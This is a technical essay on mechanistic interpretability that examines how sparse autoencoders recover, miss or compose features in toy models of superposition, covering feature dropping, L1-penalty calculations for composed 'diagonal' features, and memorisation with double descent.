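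Cosine similarity is also undefined for a column of length zero. In practice, training often leaves a tiny nonzero column instead, and its arbitrary direction counts as a full target in the score. In the plane of this example, 57% of random directions have an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with one of the two latents. The three dropped features would therefore add 1.7 false matches on average, raising a score of 2 of 5 to nearly 4 of 5. A researcher who uses cosine similarity to score an SAE against the generating features needs to check the column lengths first.

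This example idealises the SAE by assuming it is perfect. With dense data, almost every hidden vector contains both stored features, so the L1 penalty favours latents that point between the two columns. A fairer test would keep the data sparse and make three of the features unimportant, for example by having each feature active in 5% of inputs and giving those three an importance of 0.01. The loss would still favour dropping the three, but most nonzero hidden vectors would each lie along just one column. The SAE would then have a good chance of finding both columns, and the two scores would still disagree.

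### Short columns and the autoencoder's own threshold

In the five-feature example, each column has length 0 or 1, but training can also settle on a length in between. Consider again two features in one dimension. The first has importance 1 and a column of length 1, and the second has a column of length s pointing the other way. When the second feature is active alone, the readout returns s²x₂ instead of x₂. When both are active, the first output is too low by the smaller of x₁ and sx₂. If the data are sparse and I is about as small as p, the loss is approximately

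L(s) = Ip(1 − s²)²/3 + p²(s²/3 − s³/6)

The first term falls as the column gets longer, because the model returns more of the second feature. The second term rises, because a longer column interferes more with the first feature. The minimum is at s = 0 as long as I is below about 0.43p. When I reaches that threshold, the minimum jumps to s = 0.59, and it approaches 1 as I increases further. With p = 5% and I = 0.025, the best length is 0.75, and the model returns 0.56 for an input of 1 in the second feature.

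A feature whose column in W is shorter than 1 is only partly stored, but the cosine score does not show this. The cosine divides by the column's length, so a latent along the column scores 1 whether the column has length 1 or 0.59. Because an SAE's decoder directions have length 1, the difference appears in the size of the activations. Matching activations by correlation does not reveal it, because correlation ignores scale. To detect it, a researcher has to compare the size of the activation with the size of the generating value, or read the column's length directly from W.

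An SAE with an L1 penalty also has a threshold of its own. Suppose only one feature is active and a latent points along its column. The hidden vector has length a = sx, and the latent's activation z minimises

(a − z)² + λz

This is smallest at z = a − λ/2. But an activation can't be negative, so when a is λ/2 or less, the best value is z = 0. The latent therefore stays off unless x is greater than λ/(2s).

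With λ = 0.4, the cutoff is at a = 0.2. A feature with a column of length 1 loses the lowest 20% of its active values, and one with a column of length 0.59 loses the lowest 34%. A feature with a column of length 0.15 never activates the latent, because x is at most 1 and so a is at most 0.15. Using a latent for this feature would not lower the training loss, since the penalty would outweigh the gain in reconstruction for every input.

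The toy model and the SAE drop features for different reasons. The toy model drops a feature when the interference it causes outweighs its importance, while the SAE drops a feature when its contribution to h is too short relative to λ, regardless of importance. An SAE can therefore miss a feature that the readout uses. Retraining the SAE with a smaller λ helps distinguish features it missed from those the toy model dropped, because it can recover a feature with a short column but not one with a zero column. A TopK SAE has no cutoff set by λ, but it often omits a feature with a short column because features with longer columns fill the k places.

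### How many dimensions the model needs to store everything

The effect of width is hard to see with two or three features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained toy models with 10,000 equally important and equally frequent features. On average, 50 features were active at once, with values drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Every column had length 1 at the start of training.

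In narrow models, training shrank the columns of some features almost to zero and left the rest with nearly equal lengths of order 1. The features were interchangeable, so chance must have decided which ones the model dropped. Wider models stored more features, until at a critical width every feature had a column of similar length. Guo and colleagues call these two phases partial and full representation.

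A model that represents only some of the features can still store them in superposition. Even the narrow models stored more features than they had dimensions, and the number of stored features per dimension peaked around the transition. At a width of 350, which the researchers already count as full representation, the model stored about 29 features per dimension.

To count the stored features without choosing a cutoff, Guo and colleagues used the participation ratio of the column lengths sᵢ:

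r = (Σᵢ sᵢ²)² / Σᵢ sᵢ⁴

If k columns have the same length and the rest are zero, r equals k. For the five features above, with lengths 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, r is 2. Lengths of 1 and 0.75 give r = 1.85, so a partly stored feature adds less than one. But r does not depend on overall scale. Five columns of length 0.1 give r = 5, even though a tied readout would return only a hundredth of each value.

A comparison of costs explains the transition. A dropped feature adds an error proportional to how often it is active, whatever the width. A stored feature adds interference, which grows with the number of active features and falls as the model gets wider. Storing one more feature also increases the interference on all the others, which doubles the critical width compared with a calculation that considers each feature alone. For these data, the resulting estimate is

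m* ≈ E ln(n/E)

where n is the number of features and E the average number active. With n = 10,000 and E = 50, it gives 265 dimensions, somewhat below the 350 at which the trained models were safely in the full phase. The estimate assumes that E is large and that n is much larger still.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* built its control activations from known directions, using 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 features active on average. The formula gives an estimate of 102 dimensions for this data, so a toy model trained on similar data might well drop some features, whereas the synthetic activations contain all of them. An SAE that recovered every direction in the control could therefore miss generating features in a trained model of the same size.

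When some features were more frequent than others, the model was most likely to drop the rare ones, and it needed more dimensions to store all the features. Guo and colleagues trained no SAEs, but their results imply that an SAE's score against the generating features should rise as the toy model gets wider, even if the SAE recovers the same share of the features the model represents.

### The same data can produce different lists

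Two toy models can store different features even when they have the same data and width. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore changed only the optimiser's weight decay. Ordinary weight decay shrinks all the weights a little at each step. They also used negative weight decay, which pulls the length of every column towards 1.

Liu and colleagues varied how quickly frequency fell from the most common feature to the rarest, and counted a feature as represented if its column was longer than 1/2. With positive weight decay, the model represented a share of features on the order of m/n, mainly the most frequent ones. They call this weak superposition. With negative weight decay, it represented nearly all the features, which they call strong superposition. Most columns had lengths near 0 or 1, so the exact cutoff between those values made little difference.

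The loss confirms that the model did not store the missing features. If the model stored some features perfectly and returned 0 for the others, the loss would be 4/3 times the sum of the dropped features' frequencies, where 4/3 is the average square of an active value in these data. The measured loss was close to this prediction under weak superposition. Under strong superposition, the prediction was nearly zero but the measured loss was not, because stored features interfered with each other.

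A researcher therefore can't work out what a particular network has stored from a list of generating features, even if they know how frequent each feature is. What the network stores also depends on the training settings. Negative weight decay makes the length test less informative, because the optimiser pushes columns towards length 1 whether or not the readout can return the corresponding features accurately.

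The choice of cutoff matters more in strong superposition, where Liu and colleagues found that roughly m²/2 features had columns longer than 1. For 1,000 features in 20 dimensions, that rule gives about 200, while a cutoff of 1/2 would count nearly all 1,000. Frequent features were more likely to have columns longer than 1. Guo and colleagues found the reverse in one of their models that represented every feature. More frequent features had slightly shorter columns there because they had less interference and needed less correction for it. So unless a column is near zero, its length is not a reliable guide to how well the model stores the feature.

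### An SAE trained on models that drop features

Longon and colleagues used column lengths to interpret an SAE experiment. They wanted to know whether two toy models with different random starts had learned the same features. Each feature was active in 10% of inputs, and importance fell from 1 for the first of the 64 features to about 0.11 for the last. The researchers counted a feature as shared if the product of its column lengths in the two models was at least 1.

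They describe this threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and it has odd consequences. A feature with a length of 0.95 in both models fails because the product is 0.90, while one with lengths of 0.5 and 2 passes. Still, the overall pattern was clear, since the models with 8 hidden neurons shared few features and those with 32 both represented nearly all 64.

The TopK SAEs had 64 latents and were trained on 80% of about 10 million inputs. On the remaining inputs, the latents correlated better with the generating features than the neurons did, and the gap widened as the number of neurons increased. Longon and colleagues attribute the widening to the dropped features, which no SAE can recover and for which both correlations fall to zero.

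An average over all 64 generating features depends on both how many features the model stored and how well the SAE recovered them. If a model stored 16 features and its SAE recovered each with a correlation of 0.95, the average would be only 0.24. A poor SAE on a model that stored all 64 features could have the same average.

The same problem affects comparisons between models. With 16 and 32 neurons, the two models' SAE latents matched each other much better than their neurons did. With 8 neurons, the latents matched worse. The researchers suspect that the two small models had too few features in common, which is plausible, but they did not test this separately.

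Dropped features also change the correct k for the SAE. On average, 6.4 of the 64 generating features are active at once. If the model stores only 16 of them, and these are active as often as the rest, a hidden vector contains 1.6 active features on average. Setting k to match the generating data would then make it four times too high, which can lead the SAE to learn directions that mix features. The paper does not report its k. To choose k well, a researcher needs to know, before training the SAE, which features the network represents.

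### What counts as represented

Column length is a convenient test because it needs only W, but it doesn't measure how accurately a decoder can read the feature. Shi and colleagues show how much that accuracy depends on the decoder, using an opposite pair of features that are either 0 or 1. They measure accuracy by R², the share of a feature's variance that the decoder explains. If each feature is active in a fraction p of inputs, a ReLU decoder has an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.95 when p is 5%. The best linear decoder has an R² of 0.5 however sparse the features are. If a feature must have an R² of 0.9 to count as represented, one dimension represents both features under the ReLU decoder and neither under the linear decoder, although W and h are the same.

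The training loss can move the boundary much further. Suppose a toy model has no ReLU and its loss counts only the error on one target feature, which is always active, even though other features may be weakly active at the same time. A model trained this way on 100 features in two dimensions gave every feature a direction. When the features were switched on one at a time, the correct output was the largest for 31 of them.

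The failures occur because neighbouring columns point in nearly the same direction and differ slightly in length. If 100 columns are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours are 3.6 degrees apart, and the cosine of that angle is 0.998. A neighbour whose column is 0.2% longer than the target's can then produce the larger output. If the columns were evenly spaced and exactly equal in length, all 100 features would pass the test.

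The ordinary loss would rule this arrangement out. With unit columns and no ReLU, one active feature of value x produces false outputs on the others whose squares add up to 49x². Dropping the feature would give an error of only x². Adding a ReLU removes the negative outputs but still leaves an error of 24x². A loss that ignores inactive features makes the task much easier because it doesn't penalize these false outputs, but storing a feature is not enough if later layers also receive false values for dozens of others. Some networks, such as classifiers, only need the correct answer to have the highest output and may tolerate such interference. The result is still evidence about a different task, so it is not a counterexample to the original toy model.

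This model represents 100 features if any nonzero column counts and 31 if the correct output must be the largest. A cosine score is not enough to decide how many of them an SAE should recover. If an SAE had only 20 latents, spaced evenly around the circle, every column would be within 9 degrees of one of them, a cosine of at least about 0.988, so all 100 features would count as recovered.

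## A toy model trained on pairs of features

An SAE can learn the wrong directions even when the toy model has stored every generating feature. One proposed cause is the L1 penalty. If two features often occur together, using a single latent for the pair incurs a smaller penalty than using one for each, so the SAE may learn a composed feature, such as "red square", instead of "red" and "square".

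### Why an SAE might prefer combinations

Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, defined a true feature roughly as a direction that encodes one understandable quantity, changes the network's output when altered, and can't be split further. In a simple case, three such features have perpendicular directions. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together in a fixed proportion, while feature 3 is rare. Ideally, an SAE with three latents would give one to each feature. Till hypothesized that it may instead use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for the two together, leaving none for feature 3.

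We can quantify this with the SAE loss from the first section. Suppose every active feature has the value 1, feature 3 appears only by itself, and λ is 0.3. If we account for the shrinkage that the penalty causes, a latent for the combination lowers the loss by 0.15 each time features 1 and 2 occur together, and having no latent for feature 3 raises the loss by 0.72 each time feature 3 appears. The SAE therefore has a lower loss with a latent for the combination instead of feature 3 if feature 3 is less than about a fifth as common as the pair.

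A wider SAE might not solve the problem. If features 1 and 2 occur together in varying proportions, the SAE can use its extra latents to represent different mixtures of them.

Till thought this could explain feature splitting, the tendency of wider SAEs to learn more specific latents. In the language model that Bricken and colleagues studied, a narrow SAE had a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. A wider one had separate latents for "the" in complex analysis and "the" in topology and abstract algebra. Bricken and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs may be approaching a large set of very specific true features. On Till's account, the network has one feature for "the" and others for the topics, and a wider SAE has room for more of their combinations. Latents would become more specific under either account, and nobody knows the language model's true features, so we can't tell from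 this observation which account is right.

### Two sets of two features

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the hypothesis in a setting where the generating features were known. They based their data on an idea from Olah's informal note *Distributed Representations* (2023), which uses coloured shapes as examples. Each input has one feature from each of two pairs, just as a coloured shape has one colour and one shape.

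Each input has the form (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂). Exactly one x feature and exactly one y feature are active, and all four pairs are equally likely. The active values lie between 0 and 1. In one version of the data the two values are always equal, and in another the researchers draw them independently.

The toy model had two hidden dimensions. It stored x₁ and x₂ in opposite directions, and y₁ and y₂ in opposite directions along a perpendicular line. Anders and colleagues were surprised that it used superposition, because each feature is active in half the inputs. Elhage and colleagues had found that a model with two hidden dimensions stores two features and drops the rest when the features are independent and active that often.

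The structure of the data explains the difference. If the columns have length 1 and the input has x₁ = a and y₁ = b, then h = (a, b). The dot products of h with the four columns are a, −a, b and −b, and the ReLU turns these into a, 0, b and 0, which is the input. Opposite directions cause errors only when both features are active at once, and x₁ and x₂ never are. The model can therefore store all four features with no loss, even if they are not sparse.

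Anders and colleagues then trained SAEs with four latents on the hidden vectors. They varied the learning rate and λ, each by a factor of 100, and trained five SAEs from different random starts at each setting.

With equal values, most latents pointed away from the original columns and towards the diagonals between them, such as the diagonal between x₁ and y₁, which represents that pair. At one typical setting, only one of the five SAEs found any of the original directions. Only one setting in the whole scan produced an SAE that mostly matched the original features, and the researchers suspected that its λ was too low to enforce sparsity.

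With independent values, the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly at almost every setting. Some found the original directions when the learning rate was high and λ was low, but other SAEs trained at the same settings reached a lower loss with composed features. This suggests that the training objective itself favors the diagonals, as Till had predicted.

### The L1 cost of the two dictionaries

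A short calculation confirms the preference. It assumes that the SAE reconstructs h exactly and that the toy model's columns have length 1. For h = (a, b) with both values positive, latents along the original columns have activations a and b, so the penalty is

a + b

If a is the larger value, the diagonal latents that reconstruct the same vector have activations (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. These add up to √2·a, so in general the penalty is

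√2 · max(a, b)

When the two values both equal a, h lies exactly along a diagonal, so the activations sum to 1.414a with the diagonals, the lowest possible total, and to 2a with the original directions.

When the values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as in the experiments, the mean of a + b is 1 and the mean of the larger value is 2/3. The diagonals therefore have an average sparsity penalty of 0.943, which is still lower, but by less than 6%. If the toy model's columns all had some other length, both penalties would change by the same factor.

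Both dictionaries allow exact reconstruction, as does any other dictionary of two perpendicular pairs of opposite latents. The penalty falls steadily as the pairs turn from the original directions to the diagonals. Pairs that are not perpendicular need larger activations, and their penalty is never lower than that of the diagonals.

The L1 penalty also makes trained SAEs shrink their activations, so their reconstructions are not exact. Suppose an SAE multiplies all its activations by a common factor c. Anders and colleagues divided the squared error by the squared length of h, so the loss becomes

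(1 − c)² + λcM

where M is the mean penalty under exact reconstruction. At the best value of c, the loss is λM − λ²M²/4. For the values of λ in the experiments, this is always lower for the dictionary with the smaller M, so uniform shrinkage does not change which dictionary wins.

The calculation doesn't explain why the SAEs found the diagonals more reliably when the values were independent, since the diagonals' advantage is about five times larger when the values are equal. Anders and colleagues found the result strange. One possible reason, which nobody seems to have tested, is that training has fewer irregular solutions to settle into when the values are independent. Equal values put all the hidden vectors on four rays, which many irregular sets of four directions can reconstruct exactly. Independent values fill a whole square, which four latents without biases can reconstruct only as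 two opposite pairs.

### Showing the SAE single features

Anders and colleagues added inputs with only one active feature, because if features only ever appeared in pairs, one could argue that the pairs were the natural units of the data. In the version they reported, 75% of the inputs contained a single feature and 25% contained a pair, so each feature appeared alone in 18.75% of inputs and each pair appeared in 6.25%.

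More SAEs found the original features, but many still did not. The failures showed no clear trend with λ or the learning rate, and occurred even when the values in a pair were independent. The researchers concluded that the problem largely persists even when the SAE receives the true features by themselves 75% of the time.

The L1 penalty can't explain this result. On an input with one feature of value a, the penalty is a for the original directions and 1.414a for the diagonals, because reconstructing the input takes two diagonal latents. Which directions have the lower average penalty depends on the share of inputs that are pairs.

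| Share of pairs | Values in a pair | Mean penalty, original directions | Mean penalty, diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Equal | 1.000 | 0.707 |
| 100% | Independent | 1.000 | 0.943 |
| 50% | Equal | 0.750 | 0.707 |
| 50% | Independent | 0.750 | 0.825 |
| 25% | Equal | 0.625 | 0.707 |
| 25% | Independent | 0.625 | 0.766 |

With independent values, the diagonals give a lower loss than the original directions only if more than about 78% of the inputs are pairs. With equal values, the threshold is 41%. When 25% of the inputs are pairs, the original directions give a lower loss in both versions, assuming exact reconstruction and the same opposite columns in the toy model. If the best of five SAEs still learned composed features, training had failed to find the solution with the lowest loss.

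In a comment on the post, Till had suspected a training problem, though on different evidence. In the experiment with equal values, the best solution has latents pointing exactly along the diagonals, and very few of the SAEs came close to this. Till suggested that an SAE with so few parameters might get stuck in local minima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Anders replied that, in preliminary results, larger dictionaries trained on larger sets of features got stuck less.

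Earlier theory helps show where such minima could lie. Two opposite latents with non-negative activations are equivalent to one direction whose coefficient can have either sign. The problem is therefore a two-dimensional case of L1 dictionary learning, which seeks the basis in which the data have the smallest coefficients. Wu (2015), in *Local identifiability of $l_1$-minimization dictionary learning*, derived a condition under which the basis that generated the data is a local minimum of the expected L1 cost. In two-dimensional experiments with sparse coefficients, *Dictionary Identification* (2009) found no local minima other than the original basis, in either order.

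The same pattern appears here if we turn all four directions together. With independent values, the original directions are a local minimum whenever the data include any single features. The diagonals are a local minimum only if more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the inputs are pairs. When 25% are pairs, the penalty rises all the way from the original directions to the diagonals, so an SAE that had learned the diagonals could lower the penalty by turning its latents a little. But with equal values, the diagonals are a local minimum for any share of pairs.

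Local minima of this kind could therefore explain the failures with equal values but not those with independent values. Real training also moves the latents separately and adjusts an encoder and biases, so it can get stuck in ways that this calculation leaves out. Larger SAEs also depend on the random start. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) found that SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, a small language model, from different starts agreed more after longer training but less as the number of latents grew. This is some reason to doubt that larger dictionaries will remove the problem in general.

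### Penalising the angles between latents

As a remedy, Till had proposed penalizing the cosine similarities between decoder directions. Two composed features that share a part, such as "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics, point in similar directions, so the penalty would discourage the SAE from learning both. A reader tried a version of this on a one-layer language model, using an SAE with 8,192 latents. The reconstruction score fell from 0.846 to 0.828 at about the same L0. This shows that the penalty can work with little loss in reconstruction, but not that it brings the latents closer to the true features.

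Anders and colleagues tried two versions on their toy model, and neither helped. The first penalised the average cosine between latents. The original directions and the diagonals each consist of two opposite pairs at right angles, so in both cases the six pairwise cosines add up to −2, the lowest possible total for four directions. The penalty therefore did not favour either set.

The second version penalised the absolute value of each cosine. It had the same blind spot, and in some SAEs it also left two latents pointing in the same direction. Suppose the other two latents are opposite each other and perpendicular to this pair. Each aligned latent then has absolute cosines of 1, 0 and 0 with the others, a total of 1. To reach a more useful position, one of them has to turn, but this raises its total to 2.12 at 45 degrees, so the penalty keeps it in place.

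Later methods use related penalties. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) trained a language-model SAE with a penalty on the squared dot products between decoder directions. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes OrtSAE, which penalises high cosine similarity between directions within chunks of the dictionary, and proposes its own penalty on latents that a few other directions can reconstruct. All of these penalties depend only on the decoder directions relative to one another. Rotating the whole dictionary by 45 degrees therefore leaves the penalties unchanged, so they can't distinguish the original directions from the diagonals in this toy model.

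This is specific to two sets of two features, where the composed dictionary is a rotated copy of the original. With three colours and three shapes in perpendicular directions, the latents for "blue square" and "blue circle" would have a cosine of 0.5, compared with 0 for "blue" and "square", so a penalty on angles could favour the original features. Anders and colleagues therefore said that their negative result did not rule out such a penalty for other models.

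### Is this a failure at all?

In the comments, a reader named Ali questioned whether the SAE had failed. He argued that the SAE receives only the hidden vectors, which a different basis could also have produced, so it shouldn't be expected to recover the basis the experimenter chose. The SAE had found four directions in two opposite pairs, enough to describe all the data, and Ali counted this as a success. He added that Till had worried about features the SAE does not learn at all, whereas here it had learned all four directions, only rotated.

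In the version with independent values, the SAE's data contain evidence of the original basis, although Ali was right that they do not label it. The hidden vectors fill a square whose sides are parallel to the two lines of columns. The two coordinates of h are statistically independent along those lines but not along the diagonals, where a large value on one diagonal leaves room only for a small value on the other. A method that looks for independent coordinates, such as independent component analysis, could recover the original lines from h alone, up to their order and sign. An SAE misses them because its penalty favors small activations rather than independence.

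A second reader, Lawrence, thought the situation was worse than Ali had said. He argued that the diagonals are the principal components of the data, meaning the directions in which it varies most, and that an SAE will naturally learn them because they allow smaller activations. He was right about the activations when the two values are equal, which is the first case of the L1 calculation, but wrong about the principal components for both versions of the data. The two coordinates of h are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1/3, so the variance is 1/3 in every direction and no direction stands out as a principal component. The preference for the diagonals comes from the L1 penalty.

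Anders accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that with equal values, the actual features of the data were not the ones he had wanted, so it was not really right to call the SAE's latents composed. He wished he had used independent values from the start. After a month of further work, he also doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the problem.

Anders still thought that learning a different basis would matter in a language model. In the toy model, one can easily recover the original features from the diagonals. Adding the diagonals for (x₁, y₁) and (x₁, y₂) gives the direction of x₁, up to scale, because the two y columns cancel. But in a language model, an SAE might learn "the in context A", "the in context B" and "the in context C", and he did not know how one would recover "the" from these.

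If t is the direction of "the" and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the directions of the contexts, the SAE learns t + c₁, t + c₂ and t + c₃. Adding any vector to t and subtracting it from all three contexts gives the same sums, so the sums do not determine t without further evidence, such as inputs on which a context appears without the word. Anders was also unsure whether "the" is a real feature of language models, and he could not learn this from the toy experiment.

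### What the toy model's readout uses

The argument in the comments was mostly about what the data contain, but the toy model also has a readout, which treats the original directions and the diagonals differently. Each of its four outputs depends only on the component of h along one original column. If we start from an input with x₁ and y₁ active and move h slightly in the direction of the column of x₁, only the output for x₁ changes. If we instead move h by δ along the diagonal, the outputs for x₁ and y₁ both rise by 0.71δ.

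*Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* argues that a model's features should be recognisable from its weights without the full dataset, as they are in toy models. By that standard, the represented features are x₁, x₂, y₁ and y₂, which are also the generating features. An SAE that learns the diagonals has recovered none of them. Each diagonal is 45 degrees from the nearest column, which gives a cosine of 0.71. This is the lowest score that two perpendicular pairs of opposite latents can get.

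This SAE scores equally badly against the features that generated the data and those the toy model represents, unlike an SAE trained on a toy model that drops features. Ali therefore can't defend it by switching from one list to the other, and would need a different standard, such as whether the latents describe the distribution of h efficiently.

The readout uses the original features only because the loss compares its outputs with them, so h alone can tell us little about how it is used. In the version with equal values, suppose a second network has the same matrix W, but its task is to report which pair is present and how strongly. Its readout could take the dot product of h with each diagonal, divide by √2 and apply a ReLU. If x₁ and y₁ both have the value a, the output for that pair is a and the other three outputs are 0, so this network also has zero loss.

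The two networks produce identical hidden vectors, but one reads four separate features and the other reads four pairs. An SAE trained on h would receive the same data in both cases, so it could not distinguish the networks. If it learned the diagonals, it would be wrong about the first network and right about the second.

### Larger sets of colours and shapes

Critics of methods that look only at activations have made the same argument with colours and shapes. Suppose a network represents blue squares, red squares, blue circles and red circles, and its later layers read the colour and the shape separately. An SAE with four latents will learn one for each coloured shape, because then only one latent has to be active at a time instead of two. The critics doubt that adjusting the sparsity penalty would help, since this dictionary is sparser than one with separate latents for colour and shape.

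The example depends on using two sets of two features, which give four features and four pairs. With n features in each set, there are 2n features but n² pairs. Anders and colleagues noted that as n grows, each pair becomes rarer compared with the features in it, and they expected SAEs to recover the original features once the pairs were rare enough. With ten colours and ten shapes, for instance, each feature would appear in 10% of inputs but each pair in 1%. An SAE with 20 latents could represent all 20 features or only 20 of the 100 pairs.

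However, a wide enough SAE can give every pair its own latent. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates this with three colours and three shapes. An SAE with six latents might learn each colour and each shape separately, while one with nine might learn all nine coloured shapes and so need only one active latent per input.

They also looked for composition in real language models. They trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 Small, and found that many latents split into interpretable parts. The parts of a latent for Einstein, for example, included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". The parts resembled latents from smaller SAEs, and some latents in larger SAEs had high cosine similarity with several latents in a smaller one.

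This fits Till's account of wider SAEs better than an account in which each latent only splits into finer versions of itself. But it does not show that GPT-2 uses "scientist" and "Germany" separately when it processes Einstein's name. Later layers can still use a direction as a unit when it is close to a sum of other directions, as the second toy network does with pairs.

Sparsity does not always favour composed features. The critics gave a counterexample with two sets of nine features, in which three features from each set are active on average. A dictionary of the 18 separate features then needs six active latents, while a dictionary of all 81 pairs needs nine if it activates a latent for every pair present. They concluded that a well-tuned SAE would learn the separate features.

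This holds if sparsity means the number of active latents, but the L1 penalty can lead to the opposite result. Suppose exactly three features in each set are active, each with the value 1 and in perpendicular directions. The six separate latents have a total activation of 6. The nine pair latents can each have an activation of √2/3, for a total of 4.24, so the L1 penalty is still lower for pairs. If the number of active features varies, the right activation for a pair latent depends on how many other features are active, which a one-layer encoder can't compute exactly. The pairs would then have a higher reconstruction error, and which dictionary had the lower total loss would depend on λ.

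The critics did not take the greater sparsity of the 18-feature dictionary as proof that the network uses those features, since the 81 pairs might be more convenient for its later layers. The sparsest dictionary may contain pairs when the network uses separate features, or separate features when the network uses pairs, so finding it does not show which the network uses. One reader objected that someone who looked only at the activations could still notice that colour and shape vary separately. The critics agreed, but answered that a structure can be present in the activations without the network using it.

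Another reader thought the choice between "red square" and "red" mattered less than the critics believed. Every red thing in the example is a square or a circle, so a researcher could add up the effects of "red square" and "red circle" on later layers to get the effect of "red". This works if the SAE has a latent for every red shape. An SAE with latents only for the common combinations would give an incomplete answer, and the researcher would need to know which combinations were missing.

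## A toy model that memorises its training examples

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy models on fresh inputs throughout, so memorising an input could not help a model. In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (2023), Henighan, Carter and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed set of T examples. When T was small, the model stored the examples instead of the features that generated them.

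### The same model with limited data

The data had n = 10,000 equally important features, each active in 0.1% of examples, so an example contained ten active features on average. Henighan and colleagues drew the active values uniformly between 0 and 1 and then rescaled every example to length 1. They mostly studied models with two hidden dimensions, which they could plot, but also trained wider ones. The training set size, T, ranged from a few examples to many thousands.

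At this sparsity, two random examples have no active feature in common about 99% of the time, which makes them perpendicular. A small dataset also contains little evidence about individual features. Among 100 examples, about 9,050 of the 10,000 features never appear, and 906 of the remaining 950 or so appear only once. If ten features appear only in the same single example, the data gives no way to tell them apart.

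### Examples on a polygon

For small T, the columns of W looked scattered, but the hidden vectors of the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners.

To measure this, Henighan and colleagues calculated how much of a dimension each example gets:

D = ‖hₜ‖² / Σₛ (ĥₜ·hₛ)²

Here hₜ is the hidden vector of example t, ĥₜ is the same vector scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all the examples. When the hidden vectors form a regular polygon, the squared cosines add up to T/2, so D is 2/T. D followed this value in the models trained on small datasets.

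A short construction shows how the model can memorise so many examples in two dimensions. Suppose the examples are exactly perpendicular, and place their hidden vectors at the corners of a polygon with radius r. Let xₜᵢ be the value of feature i in example t, and choose

wᵢ = Σₜ xₜᵢhₜ and bᵢ = −c Σₜ xₜᵢ

The model then maps example t to hₜ. If feature i appears only in example t, its output when the input is example s is

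ReLU( xₜᵢ(hₜ·hₛ − c) )

When s = t, this equals xₜᵢ if r² − c = 1. For every other example, it is zero if c is at least r² cos(360°/T), the dot product of two neighbouring corners. With four or more examples, both conditions hold when r² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/T)). The radius r is then 1.203 for five examples, 6.76 for 30 and 22.5 for 100. Henighan and colleagues point out that with unlimited numerical precision, the model could memorise any number of perpendicular examples in this way.

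Two dimensions held only five sparse features in the original experiments. The same two dimensions can hold many more examples because exactly one example is present at a time and its hidden vector always has the same length. A negative bias removes small values of an ordinary feature, but examples don't have small values.

The construction also explains the disordered columns. A feature that appears in one example gets a column parallel to that example's hidden vector, and a feature that appears in two gets a column between the two hidden vectors. A feature that never appears keeps roughly its random starting weights. Hobbhahn (2023), in *More Findings on Memorization and Double Descent*, found such columns in a related network, where they formed a small rectangle around the origin because the software had drawn the starting weights from a uniform distribution.

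### From examples to features

With about 5,000 or more examples, the columns formed the polygon. Five of the 10,000 features had long columns that pointed to the corners of a pentagon, and the model barely represented the rest. So the model still represented very few of the features that generated the data, but those it did represent were among them.

Between about 700 and 5,000 examples, neither the columns nor the hidden vectors showed a clean structure, and the loss on new data (the test loss) peaked. This pattern, in which the test loss gets worse before it improves as the dataset or the model grows, is called double descent. Henighan and colleagues trained four models on different random datasets at each size to check that the peak was not due to chance. Wider models also had ranges in which more data or more dimensions raised the test loss. With four hidden dimensions, raising the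 weight decay to 1, a hundred times the usual setting, removed the peak.

In two dimensions, the loss peaked at about 1.01, only slightly above the loss of 1 for a model that always outputs zero (every example has length 1). The generalising models did not do much better than 1, since returning five of 10,000 features perfectly would lower the loss by only 0.0005.

Adam Jermyn repeated the experiment for a comment published with the paper and found the same three regimes, but at different dataset sizes. His models left the memorising regime at about 100 examples and began to generalise at 20,000, with test losses as high as 5,000 in between. Neither he nor Henighan and colleagues could find the cause of the differences.

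Jermyn also found that changing the sparsity moved the transition to learning generating features, but changing the weight decay did not. In two dimensions, the transition came once each feature had appeared in roughly ten examples, though the pattern was less clean in wider models. Hobbhahn used 1,000 features, each active in 1% of examples, and saw the transition at a tenth of the dataset size. This fits Jermyn's rule, but Hobbhahn changed both the number of features and the sparsity, so the result does not show which mattered.

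In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan later attributed the messiness of the middle regime to poor optimisation. After trying many learning rates, they found that memorising gave the lowest training loss up to about 500,000 examples, at which point each feature has appeared about 500 times. Above about 1,000 examples, the best models gradually shifted from storing single examples to storing clusters of examples with shared features. The team presented these results as preliminary.

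If they hold, ordinary training happens to find the generating features at ten appearances per feature, but memorising would still fit the training data better well beyond that point. The represented features therefore depend on the amount of training data, even when the generating features and the network stay the same. Between a few thousand and 500,000 examples, they also depend on how well the optimiser works.

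### What an SAE would learn

Nobody seems to have trained an SAE on this model's hidden vectors, so we have to infer from the SAE's loss how it would behave. The L1 penalty for a hidden vector is lowest when every active latent points along that vector. An SAE that reconstructs all T examples at the lowest possible penalty therefore needs a latent along each of the T hidden vectors.

A one-layer encoder can achieve this because a straight line can separate each corner of a polygon from all the others. A latent with a suitable bias can therefore respond to one example and stay at zero for the rest. An SAE with T latents would then have one latent per example.

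An SAE with fewer latents than examples could still have a penalty close to the minimum. Suppose there are many examples around the circle and K evenly spaced latents reconstruct them exactly. The average penalty is then 27% above the minimum when K is 4, 5% above when K is 8 and 0.6% above when K is 24. A one-layer encoder can produce the required activations with four latents but can only approximate them with 8 or 24. Even so, once an SAE has a few dozen latents, adding one for each remaining example would reduce the penalty very little.

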